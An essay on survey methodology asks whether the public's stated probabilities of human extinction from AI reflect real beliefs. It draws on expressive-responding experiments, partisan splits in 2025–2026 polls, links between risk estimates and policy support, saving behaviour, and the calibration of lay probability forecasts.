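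Bullock and colleagues included the "don't know" payment because of a simple model of what respondents want. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one of them flatters the respondent's party. She thinks that this answer has a probability *p* of being correct. She gets some satisfaction from telling the truth, some from cheering (*c*), and possibly a payment for being right (*I*). She will give the flattering answer if

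$$c \geq (1 + I)(1 - 2p)$$

A Democrat who values cheering at 0.5 and thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being correct will cheer if she isn't paid, because the right-hand side is only 0.4. If *I* is 1, the right-hand side rises to 0.8 and she gives the answer she thinks is true. But if she has no idea which answer is correct, *p* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment, so she may as well cheer unless she can also earn money by saying she doesn't know.

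The same problem would arise with extinction. A person who can't say whether 2% or 80% is closer to the truth has no reason to expect that answering 80% will lose her money. Paying her for accuracy might therefore leave her answer unchanged, even if she chose it only to send a message.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested payment on nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008. Each survey asked five questions on topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and health insurance, with a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of the 1,511 respondents were offered $2 per correct answer, and another third saw a message asking them to be as accurate as they could. Both the money and the message significantly reduced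 the differences between the parties' answers.

Prior and colleagues concluded that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless something motivates them to do otherwise. But payment can't have worked only by getting people to report facts they already knew, because some of the questions were too hard. For example, fewer than 3% of respondents could estimate the poverty rate to within one percentage point.

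### Rumors and stolen elections

Payment is a poor test of whether people believe political rumors. Someone who believes that fraud decided the 2020 election will not trust a researcher's answer key, so she could earn the money only by guessing what the researcher believes. Berinsky's experiments on rumors used other methods, including requests for honesty and *list experiments*. In a list experiment, people in one group see several statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with the rumor added to the list. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who accept the rumor, without anyone having to reveal their own view of it. If that estimate is well below the share who endorse the rumor when asked directly, some of the direct answers were probably insincere, but Berinsky found little sign of this.

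Graham and Yair used five methods to look for expressive responding in the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, and found no evidence of it. Two of the methods address *response substitution*, in which people misreport a belief because they want to answer a different question. For example, a diner who loved the waiter but hated the food might rate the service as terrible if nobody asks about the food. Letting her rate the food first should make her rating of the service more honest.

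Letting partisans give a political opinion before they judge factual claims can backfire. In February 2022, 1,496 Republicans judged several false claims, most of them about the 2020 election. Those given the chance to state their opinion of Donald Trump first endorsed slightly more of the claims than those who were not, perhaps because the earlier question reminded them of their party loyalty. A pledge to answer honestly made no difference.

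Still, some people knowingly give false answers. In one survey, people saw photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and said which crowd was larger. Trump's was obviously smaller, but about 15% of Republicans chose it, compared with 4% of Democrats. The extra Republicans probably did not believe their answer.

### Hidden beliefs or harder thinking

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reanalyzed 44 American studies in a 2026 review of two decades of this research. On average, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 19% of the answer scale. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding cut the gap by about a quarter, to 14%. Paying for correct answers worked best, reducing partisan bias by about a third. Asking for honesty had smaller effects, and list experiments showed no effect.

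The reductions in Bullock and colleagues' experiments are therefore unusually large, perhaps partly because the researchers counted only questions on which a partisan gap had appeared. The true share of expressive answers could still be higher than a quarter, since a payment or a request may not stop everyone from giving them. For questions that people answered with a slider or by typing a number, as they do in extinction surveys, the estimated effects were similar in size but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

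A smaller gap also doesn't show that unpaid respondents were hiding what they believed. Under the rival explanation, *congenial inference*, people with no answer stored in memory work one out in a way that favors their side. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers it must be high because a Republican is president. If accuracy matters more to her, she may notice that this rule is poor and use a better one. She then sincerely gives a different answer, which she didn't have in mind before.

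Some evidence supports this explanation. Rholes and Wabitsch (2024) found that paying people for accurate inflation forecasts made them put in more effort and reduced disagreement by a third. Payment also closed the gap between men's and women's forecasts. Men and women have no obvious reason to cheer for different inflation rates, so payment must do more than discourage cheering.

Other evidence points toward deliberate misreporting. In one experiment, people could choose which information to use when answering a political question. If unpaid people were seeking out convenient facts, payment should have changed their choices, but it didn't. Both explanations also predict more expressive responding among strong partisans and among educated people, who know which answers favor their party. Graham found no clear sign of either pattern. According to PoliSciData, he wants researchers to design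 experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers.

One such design tells people about the payment only after they have read the question. By then they may already have reached a convenient conclusion, so if the payment changes their answers, it is more likely because they would otherwise have misreported what they believed. The design works for only one question per person, because afterward people expect to be paid.

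An unpaid answer of 80% for the probability of extinction means different things under the two explanations. If the respondent is misreporting, she has a lower estimate that the survey missed. If she reached 80% by congenial inference, it may be the only estimate she has. It may also reflect what she thinks in daily life better than a more careful answer would, since nobody pays her to be accurate when she reads the news or votes.

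Malka and Adelman argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* that it may matter less than it seems whether partisans mean their answers. They think Trump supporters who insincerely say the election was stolen will act on the same loyalty that made them say it. Some researchers had called it good news for democracy that partisans knowingly give false answers, because they could act on what they know in the real world, but Malka and Adelman see little reason to expect this. Graham objects that people can act as if they believe something without believing it.

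Whether these answers express beliefs or attitudes would matter if the evidence about AI changed. Two voters might both answer 80% and support strict rules, one because she expects a catastrophe and the other because she dislikes AI companies. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, only the first would have a reason to reconsider the rules.

### Betting on the future

After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans swapped views of the economy. Democrats were much more positive in November 2024, but Republicans were by April 2025. This reversal looks like people cheering for their party rather than reporting their beliefs, so Graham tested that explanation with questions whose answers nobody could look up yet.

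*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment from April and May 2025 in which more than 2,800 US adults recruited through Prolific predicted unreleased official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation. A randomly chosen group could earn a $2 bonus for predicting the correct number.

Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats' without the bonus and 0.38 with it. This 14% reduction was not statistically significant. When Graham instead classified the answers by whether people expected things to improve, stay the same or get worse, the bonus did not change the gap.

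People who could earn the bonus did spend longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey window, presumably to look for information. Graham also had people write down their thoughts before they answered. The paid group's notes were about as balanced as the unpaid group's, which suggests that payment did not encourage more even-handed thinking. He concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, though he could not rule out a small effect.

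Another possibility, based on Bullock and colleagues' model, is that replacing a flattering answer with a more honest one would barely have raised people's chance of winning $2, because few could expect to predict a growth figure exactly. Some may have searched for information, remained unsure and given the flattering answer anyway. Asking about the future prevents people from looking up the answer, but it also makes them less certain, and payment affects uncertain people least.

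Another experiment, run before and after the 2024 election, had a very different result. It asked people to forecast inflation, and paying them based on their performance reduced the gap between the parties by roughly 70%. Graham asked about inflation too, but people's answers to that question were less stable over time than their other predictions, and he had changed its wording between interviews. The results may conflict because of differences in the questions or in how the payments worked. Neither result is yet a good basis for assuming that partisan forecasts about AI are sincere or insincere.

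Spending data also give reason to doubt that partisans' survey answers are sincere. According to Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending*, supporters of the winning candidate became more optimistic about the economy after the 2016 election and the four before it, but they didn't change their spending. They could still have been sincere if they expected the country to prosper without expecting a pay rise themselves. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup surveys, found that partisanship was most likely to affect answers about society as a whole and had less effect on answers about personal finances. Answers about extinction may therefore be sensitive to partisanship too, since the question is far removed from personal finances.

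### Answers as actions

The 2025 draft paper *How We Do Things with Surveys* questions whether researchers should always treat insincere answers as errors. It argues that pollsters use surveys like radar guns, which measure a car's speed whatever the driver wants, but that surveys are more like very restricted conversations. The researcher chooses the questions and the possible answers, but the respondent decides how to use them. She may report a belief, show loyalty to a group, mock a researcher she thinks is biased, or try to change what other people consider acceptable.

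The paper draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of *speech acts*, which separates the words someone uses from what she means to do with them and from their effect. A respondent who answers 80% when asked the chance of extinction from AI may mean to demand regulation, but the effect is to raise an average that newspapers will report as the public's forecast.

A false answer can still communicate something true. The paper gives the example of a man so eager to vote that he crashes his car on the way to the polls. If a survey asks whether he voted and gives him no room to explain, "yes" is false but may describe his commitment to voting better than "no". Similarly, someone who has no estimate of extinction risk but thinks governments are ignoring a serious danger may feel that 50% gets her point across better than 1%.

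On this view, people infer from a payment or an appeal for accuracy that they are taking a quiz. Prior and colleagues told respondents explicitly that the questions had right and wrong answers. Such a message would be harder to make convincing for extinction, since respondents know that the researcher doesn't have the right answer either.

The speech-act account covers so many motives that almost any answer fits one of them, so researchers need a way to find out which motive lies behind an answer. The simplest is to let respondents express the message in a separate question. A survey could ask half its respondents how strictly governments should regulate AI before asking everyone for the chance of extinction. If people were using the percentage to demand regulation, those who had already made the demand should give lower numbers. But the earlier question could also bring the dangers of AI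 to mind and push the numbers up, just as the question about Trump may have done with the false election claims.

### Liberals, conservatives and AI

Americans' concern about AI has recently split along political lines. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end humanity rose 19 points to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, ending at 44%.

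These figures measure concern, not probability. Someone can be concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, and a rise in her estimate from 1% to 3% might move her from "not very concerned" to "somewhat concerned". So the share of concerned liberals could have risen by 19 points without much change in liberals' estimates of the odds. Liberals might also have become more upset about the same odds, and some of the change could come from different people calling themselves liberal.

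When the White House changed hands in 2025, Democrats and Republicans both changed their views of the economy. If liberals and conservatives are signaling when they answer questions about AI risk, it is odd that only liberals' answers have moved. News about AI may have made conservatives more worried while loyalty to a Republican administration made them less willing to say so, leaving their answers unchanged. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. Independents, who have less reason to answer out of party loyalty, were closer to Democrats. This fits the idea that loyalty reduces the concern Republicans report, though Independents may differ from Republicans in many other ways.

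Liberals may also worry more about the future generally while a president they oppose is in office. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. So at least part of the gap appears when the question doesn't mention AI, though many respondents probably thought of AI anyway. If the president's party is the cause, the gap between liberals and conservatives should shrink or reverse after a Democrat wins the White House, as the gap in economic views has done after past elections. A gap caused by years of reading different news should last longer.

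Different levels of trust could divide people even if they read the same news. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, describes an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

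Both reactions could be reasonable. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The liberal thinks executives would be three times as likely to give such warnings if the danger were real, so she should raise her estimate to about 14%. The conservative thinks executives would give them either way, to make their products sound powerful, so he should stay at 5%. Neither is answering out of party loyalty. But a conservative could also reject the argument because he associates it with liberals, and the test can't distinguish these reasons.

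The split may also be new or limited to some questions. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Its measure combined many worries, such as inequality and discrimination, so it could have missed a divide over extinction alone.

Researchers can't settle this by paying for accurate answers about extinction, because they couldn't pay anyone if it happened. They could ask respondents to be accurate, as Prior and colleagues did, and see whether the gap between liberals and conservatives narrows. A reduction of a quarter, the average in Graham's review, would cut the 17-point gap in YouGov's figures to about 13 points. Researchers could also pay for accurate predictions about AI that can be checked within a year, such as whether a company will report a serious accident. If payment narrowed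 the gap on those questions, it would be more doubtful that liberals' and conservatives' answers about extinction express their beliefs.

Both tests would miss exaggeration that the two sides share. If liberals and conservatives were equally inclined to overstate the danger out of anger at AI companies, accurate answers would be lower on both sides and the gap would stay the same. Researchers would also have to look at the average answer. In Rholes and Wabitsch's experiment, payment reduced people's tendency to overestimate inflation by 3.4 percentage points. A drop of that size would hardly change Rethink Priorities' mean of 26% for extinction from AI, but it would remove most of the 5% that the typical college graduate gave for extinction from any cause.

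## Whether people's estimates predict their policy views and behavior

A person who believes extinction is likely should usually want someone to prevent it. In the 2018 survey of 395 American crowd workers, respondents gave their extinction probabilities and then rated how much the government should prioritize preventing extinction, from 0 (devote no resources to it) to 10 (make it the number one priority). People who gave higher probabilities tended to choose higher priorities, but the correlations were weak, at 0.19 for extinction within 50 years and 0.18 for extinction within 100 or 500 years. The probabilities therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variation in priorities.

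Random error in the answers probably lowers the observed correlation. If the probabilities had a reliability of 0.5 and the priorities a reliability of 0.7, correcting for error would raise the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.30. These reliabilities are guesses, because respondents were interviewed only once. Even at 0.30, the probabilities would account for only about a tenth of the variation in priorities.

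But the link could be weak even among people with firm beliefs. A 1% chance that everyone now alive will die amounts to about 80 million deaths on average. Someone who believes the chance is 1% has good reason to choose 10, the top of the scale, and can't go higher if she comes to believe it is 20%. The question also left out cost. The median respondent thought preventing extinction deserved a 6.2 and currently got a 2.5, but many people would probably say something similar about schools or hospitals.

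### The polls of September 2026

News reports more often present the public's fears and policy views together without showing whether the same people hold both. Three US polls in September 2026 covered both topics. The Express Tribune reported on the first, in which Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll followed within about two weeks.

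| Poll | Risk | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
| CBS News | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Americans want to slow development but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | Possible threat to human survival: 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development; 30% would stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% would slow down |

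Poll totals can't establish that people want a pause because they fear extinction, since they don't show how many people hold both views. In the Public First poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% must hold both views, and at most 48% can. If the two views were unrelated, about 30% would hold both. With these totals, people who saw a risk could even have been less likely than others to want a pause.

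The larger two majorities are, the more they must overlap, so overlap alone doesn't show that the two views are related. In Quinnipiac's poll, at least 59% of adults must be both concerned about human survival and in favor of safety standards. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect 63% to hold both.

Quinnipiac's polling shows that people can want rules for AI without fearing for human survival. A quarter of adults were not concerned about AI threatening human survival, but 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI. Even if the other 9% were all unconcerned, that leaves about 16% of adults, or nearly two-thirds of the unconcerned, who thought guardrails important.

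Concern about jobs is one obvious reason to support government action on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work like his own to self-driving trucks.

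In the Public First poll, people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%) and to want a pause (58% to 44%). Party loyalty could explain both gaps, so they don't show that people's views of the risk affected their views of a pause.

Some pollsters do report the answers to both questions together. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% therefore did both. This means that about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures rough, but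 about nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their top two.

Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. On this reading, many of the 27% accept the statement about extinction, but it has little influence on their politics. However, ranking in the top two is a demanding standard for any issue. A voter could sincerely expect extinction, think that neither party will do anything about it, and vote based on food prices.

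### Linking each person's answers

A proper test of the link compares each respondent's view of the risk with their view of the policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* does this with its 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. All the main measures are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

- **Perceived risk** combines agreement with four statements. One is that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the others are that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations.
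- **Support for slowing AI** combines support for public campaigns to slow development, support for regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, scored in reverse.
- **Support for bans** covers AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI.
- **Trust in AI** covers chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

The study also measured trust in AI companies and in government. The next table shows how many standard deviations support rises when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. The estimates hold constant the other predictors, as well as age, sex, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI.

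| Predictor | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The other measures alone explained 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% in support for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

This link is much stronger than the one in 2018, partly because the measures are more alike. Agreeing that AI "may be harmful" to future generations expresses a fairly mild worry, not a probability of extinction. Respondents agreed with that statement most (5.07 on average) and with the extinction statement least (3.86, just below the midpoint). The regressions used only the average of the four statements, so they cannot show whether the extinction statement predicted anything by itself.

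A habit of agreeing with statements may also have strengthened the link. If people answered consistently, their average scores for supporting and opposing the same regulation would sum to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which sum to 8.30, so people agreed with both slightly too often. The scale for slowing AI includes a reversed item, which removes part of this effect. The scale for bans has no reversed item, and perceived risk had a larger coefficient there. The researchers checked whether a single factor lay behind all their measures. It accounted for 37% of the variation, below the 50% they treated as worrying, but they acknowledged that this check was not definitive.

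Asking people to choose between options reduces the bias from respondents who tend to agree with any statement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

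The random variation shows that the safety goal itself made people more likely to choose a proposal. But people who saw more risk in AI may have differed in other ways, so we can't conclude that seeing AI as risky caused a preference for safety. The risk in question also wasn't extinction, and a respondent could reasonably want safety first because they fear unfair policing by algorithm.

### Separating the estimate from the feeling

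Dislike of AI could produce all these results, since people who dislike it may both call it dangerous and want to ban it. To show that stated probabilities express beliefs, researchers need to find that these probabilities still predict policy views among people who feel the same about AI.

The 2023 study comes close, because trust in AI is at least related to liking it. For two predictors, the standardized coefficient of the first depends on three correlations:

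$$\beta_R = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{TS}\,r_{RT}}{1 - r_{RT}^2}$$

Here *R* is perceived risk, *S* is support for slowing AI and *T* is trust in AI. The study's correlations were 0.60 between risk and support, −0.46 between trust and support, and −0.43 between risk and trust. The formula gives

$$\beta_R = \frac{0.60 - 0.46 \times 0.43}{1 - 0.43^2} \approx 0.49$$

This matches the coefficient in the full model. Holding trust constant therefore reduces the link between risk and support only from 0.60 to 0.49.

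However, trust in chatbots and robots may capture only part of how people feel about AI. A single unmeasured feeling could produce all three correlations in the survey: 0.60 between the risk score and support for slowing AI, −0.43 between the risk score and trust, and −0.46 between trust and support. This would happen if the feeling correlated 0.75 with the risk score, −0.57 with trust and 0.80 with support, and the three measures had nothing else in common, since each correlation between two measures would then be the product of their correlations with the feeling. The risk score would have a coefficient of 0.49 because it measured the feeling better than trust did, even if nobody had any belief about the odds.

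The data can't rule this out, but further research could weaken the case for it. Researchers could measure liking for AI with a wider set of questions, covering its products, its makers and its effects on daily life. They could also analyze the extinction statement separately from the three about harm, since the survey data are public. Rethink Priorities also has suitable data, because in April 2023 it asked the same 2,444 adults about extinction, a pause on some AI research, and regulation like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the US.

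Asking about different policies would help distinguish beliefs from attitudes more than adding statistical controls would. A rule that companies must prove they can shut down a powerful system would mainly reduce the risk of catastrophe. A special tax on AI companies' profits, distributed to everyone, would hurt the companies without making their systems much safer. People who dislike AI companies should tend to support both. If stated probabilities are beliefs, then among people who feel the same way about AI companies, those who give higher probabilities should show more support for the shutdown rule but no more for the tax.

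Experiments that change people's estimates face a similar problem. The Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos raised the mean estimate of extinction risk by about 7 points in 2023. Suppose a similar video raised estimates by the same amount and support for a pause by 10 points. Dividing 10 by 7 suggests that each extra point of probability adds about 1.4 points of support. This is correct only if the video affected support solely by changing people's estimates, but a video about the end of humanity is likely to make AI look sinister as well.

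Researchers could compare this video with a second one, such as one showing AI companies exploiting low-paid workers, after checking that both make people dislike AI equally. If both videos raised support for a pause equally, but only the first raised the estimated risk of extinction, the change in the estimate probably would not explain the added support. If the first raised support by much more, people would seem to be using their estimates to form their views on a pause.

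### Believers with reasons to oppose a policy

The test can also fail in the other direction, because someone can believe that extinction is likely and still oppose a policy meant to prevent it. On a simple account, a person should support the policy if

$$p \cdot e \cdot L > C$$

where *p* is the probability of extinction without the policy, *e* is the share of that risk the policy would remove, *L* is how bad she thinks extinction would be and *C* is the policy's cost to things she cares about. Researchers ask about *p* and see whether she supports the policy. They rarely ask about the rest.

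A voter who gives a higher probability of human extinction can have less reason to support a pause on AI development in the US. Suppose one voter puts the chance at 20% but thinks China would build the same systems anyway, so a pause would remove only a hundredth of the risk, or 0.2 percentage points. Another puts the chance at 1% but thinks a pause would halve it, a reduction of 0.5 points.

Faith in the government's ability to act does seem to matter. In the 2023 study, the measure of trust in government combined one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Its coefficients were 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans. With only the trust question, both fell to 0.08. The belief that regulation can work may therefore matter more than trust in the people who regulate, although a single question is also a noisier measure. In Lundgren and Tallberg's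 survey, trust in government did not predict whether people thought AI required regulation, but people can think regulation is necessary without expecting their own government to do it well.

Many Americans have such doubts. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, few respondents thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

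Values affect *L* and *C*. In the 2018 survey, 20 people said the government should devote nothing to preventing extinction. Some may have thought extinction impossible, while others may have wanted a smaller government or not cared much about what happens after they die. A person with a sick child might also accept a 2% risk from AI for a better chance of a cure, and tell a pollster that AI development should continue.

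This account also suggests a way to tell beliefs from attitudes. Since *p* and *e* multiply, a high estimate of the risk should increase support for a policy mostly among people who think the policy would work, while dislike of AI should increase support even among people who doubt it would. The 2023 study included perceived risk and trust in government as separate predictors, which assumes that perceived risk has the same effect on support at every level of trust. Adding an interaction between the two would be a small change to the analysis.

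### Acting on the odds and changing them

Private behavior avoids some of these problems because people can do things like spend their savings without a government's help. But actions meant to change the odds of extinction are a poor test of belief. Whether someone should join a protest or give up chatbots depends on how much her own action would lower the risk, which for almost everyone is practically nothing, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Actions that adapt to the odds, such as retiring early, are a better test because they depend on the probability itself.

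SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes people who read a researcher's warning about extinction and within the hour ask a chatbot to draft an email. In the October 2025 YouGov survey it cites, 53% of US adults thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can consistently hold both views and keep using chatbots, because a dangerous industry can make a useful product and one customer leaving will not make the industry safer.

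People who avoid AI may be expressing a feeling about it. Respondents in the 2023 study reported how often they encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI. The average of the two correlated 0.49 with trust in AI but only −0.11 with perceived risk, so people who saw more danger in AI encountered it only slightly less often. However, familiarity could create trust. Reading the news could also make frequent users more aware of the dangers, which would hide a tendency for worried people to stay away.

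Some people can realistically aim to change the odds. SmarterArticles reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the main stage of training AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His choice of job could plausibly affect what such companies build, or at least what other people think of them. A junior-high science teacher with the same estimate could not have a comparable effect by resigning.

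Worry in daily life is a poor measure for a different reason. The median answer in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey was a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That is only about 0.2% a year, roughly a 40-year-old American's yearly chance of dying from any cause. Most 40-year-olds know that they could die this year but seldom think about it. Worry may also depend on whether people can do anything about the risk. Someone waiting for a test result may worry less once she accepts that she can't change it.

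### Saving for a future that may not come

Saving is a weak test of whether people believe in a small extinction risk, even though money in a pension is useless to a person if everyone is dead. A yearly extinction risk of 0.2% lowers the average payoff from saving about as much as a cut in the interest rate from 5% to 4.8%, and few people would rearrange their finances over that.

The effect is much larger for someone who gives an 80% chance by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly from 2023, it is about 2% a year, which is like cutting the interest rate from 5% to about 3%. It also implies a 47% chance of extinction within thirty years. A 35-year-old who believes this should think hard before locking money away until she is 65.

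During the Cold War, economists tested whether fear of war reduced saving. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Joel Slemrod compared US saving with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it judges that the danger has grown. Americans saved a smaller share of their income when the clock was closer to midnight. In a 1990 paper, Slemrod compared countries and found that where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, private saving was about 4 percentage points lower. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett later reported that individual Americans who thought nuclear war less likely also tended to save more.

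The clock is a questionable measure of what the public feared. The *Bulletin* moved it only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, and did not move it during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. With so few changes, the pattern in saving could be due to almost anything else that varied over those decades, such as inflation, taxes or pension benefits. Later events also count against a strong effect. In 1991 the *Bulletin* moved the clock to 17 minutes from midnight, the furthest it has ever been, yet Americans' personal saving rate fell for most of the following decade.

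The difference between countries seems too large for fear of war to explain directly. If only the extra 10% of people who thought war likely saved less, and they earned average incomes, each would have had to reduce their saving by 40% of their income to lower the whole country's saving by 4% of income. Most households don't save nearly that much. Others in those countries may have been somewhat more afraid too, but the countries probably also differed in other ways that affect saving.

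The survey of individuals avoids the problem of comparing whole countries, but people's outlook on life could affect both answers. A pessimist may expect war and also see little point in planning. Even if fear of war reduced saving, people might have been thinking of a war they would survive. A nuclear war can destroy houses, banks and currencies but leave many people alive, so someone who expects one has reason to spend her money beforehand, even if she never considers extinction.

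For AI, other expectations could hide the effect of extinction estimates on saving. A person who thinks AI may cause extinction may also think it could soon take her job, which is a reason to save more. Or she may expect that, if humanity survives, AI will make everyone so rich that savings hardly matter. Researchers would have to ask about all three possibilities. They would also have to follow the same people over time to see whether their pension contributions change when their estimates do. Automatic enrollment makes this harder, because many people never choose how much to contribute.

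Decisions about careers and children raise similar difficulties. Someone who expects extinction within twenty years has less reason to start ten years of medical training, unless she would enjoy it or wants to spend her remaining time helping people. A couple who put the chance at 15% by 2100 still think a child born now will probably live a full life. At 80%, one couple might decide against having a child who could die young, while another might think twenty happy years are worth having. A researcher who counted only births would see opposite results, even though both couples acted on the same belief.

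Researchers would therefore learn more by comparing how people live before and after their estimates change than by asking whether believers live differently from everyone else. This is especially true for people who give very high estimates and still have large decisions ahead of them.

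## How lay probabilities perform on questions that resolve

Since the early 1990s, economists have asked large samples of the public for the percent chance of events in their own lives, such as losing a job or living to 75, and then checked what happened. The results are the best evidence that ordinary people can report beliefs as numbers.

Economists had avoided such questions for a generation. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) traces their distrust to the 1950s and early 1960s, when surveys asked people to describe their expected finances in words and the answers did little to predict what they bought. Many economists decided to trust only what people do. But choices seldom reveal beliefs by themselves. In one bargaining game, a player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who offers half may care about fairness, or may be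 selfish and expect the other player to refuse a lower offer. Similarly, a voter's support for AI rules doesn't by itself show what she believes.

Manski argues that the early surveys were flawed because they measured likelihood in words. Two people who call a job loss "fairly likely" may have different odds in mind, and a few phrases can't distinguish many degrees of likelihood. Researchers can compare percentages with one another and with how often events happen. In 1966 the economist F. Thomas Juster proposed asking consumers how likely they were to buy a car or an appliance, on a scale from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. He found that these answers predicted purchases better than yes-or-no answers did. Randle and Eckersley's extinction survey also had 1 in 100 as its lowest option, which does little harm in questions about purchases but may matter more in questions about extinction.

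### Sorting people and matching rates

Answers have *predictive validity* if people who give higher numbers experience the event more often. They have *calibration* if the numbers match the actual rates, so that the event happens to 30% of the people who say 30%. Researchers often check only the averages:

$$\text{predictive validity: } \bar{p}_1 > \bar{p}_0 \qquad\qquad \text{calibration on average: } \bar{p} = \bar{y}$$

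Here $\bar{p}_1$ is the mean answer of people who went on to experience the event, $\bar{p}_0$ is the mean answer of those who didn't, $\bar{p}$ is the mean for everyone and $\bar{y}$ is the share who experienced it. Neither property guarantees the other. If every worker said 18% and 18% lost their jobs, the average would be correct, but nobody could tell from the answers who was most at risk. If workers could judge their own risk accurately but reported half of it, their answers would still rank them by risk, but the average would be too low.

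The largest test of survival estimates comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which re-interviews older Americans every two years. In *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, Hurd and McGarry (2002) analyzed 11,090 people aged 46 to 65 who were asked in 1992 for their chances of living to 75. The 183 who died before the next interview had given an average of 45%, compared with 65% among those still alive. Among people with the same self-rated health, illnesses and smoking habits, the answers still predicted death, but only about half as strongly.

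People also changed their answers about their own survival when they had reason to. Among new illnesses, cancer lowered the answers most. A parent's death lowered them too, but did not change how people rated their own health. Hurd and McGarry conclude that the answers contain an expectation and do not just restate how healthy someone feels. Nobody has yet shown this as clearly for answers about extinction.

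Their check on calibration was less direct, because most respondents were still far from 75. They compared the answers with life tables, which give death rates by age. For people born between 1931 and 1941, the average answer for living to 75 was 65%, and the life table gave 68%. For living to 85, the figures were 43% and 35%. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) reports that many respondents don't allow for yearly death rates rising with age, which would lead them to overestimate their chance of reaching 85. Although the overall averages at 75 were close, women underestimated their chances, giving 66% against an actual 75%, and men overestimated theirs, giving 62% against 59%.

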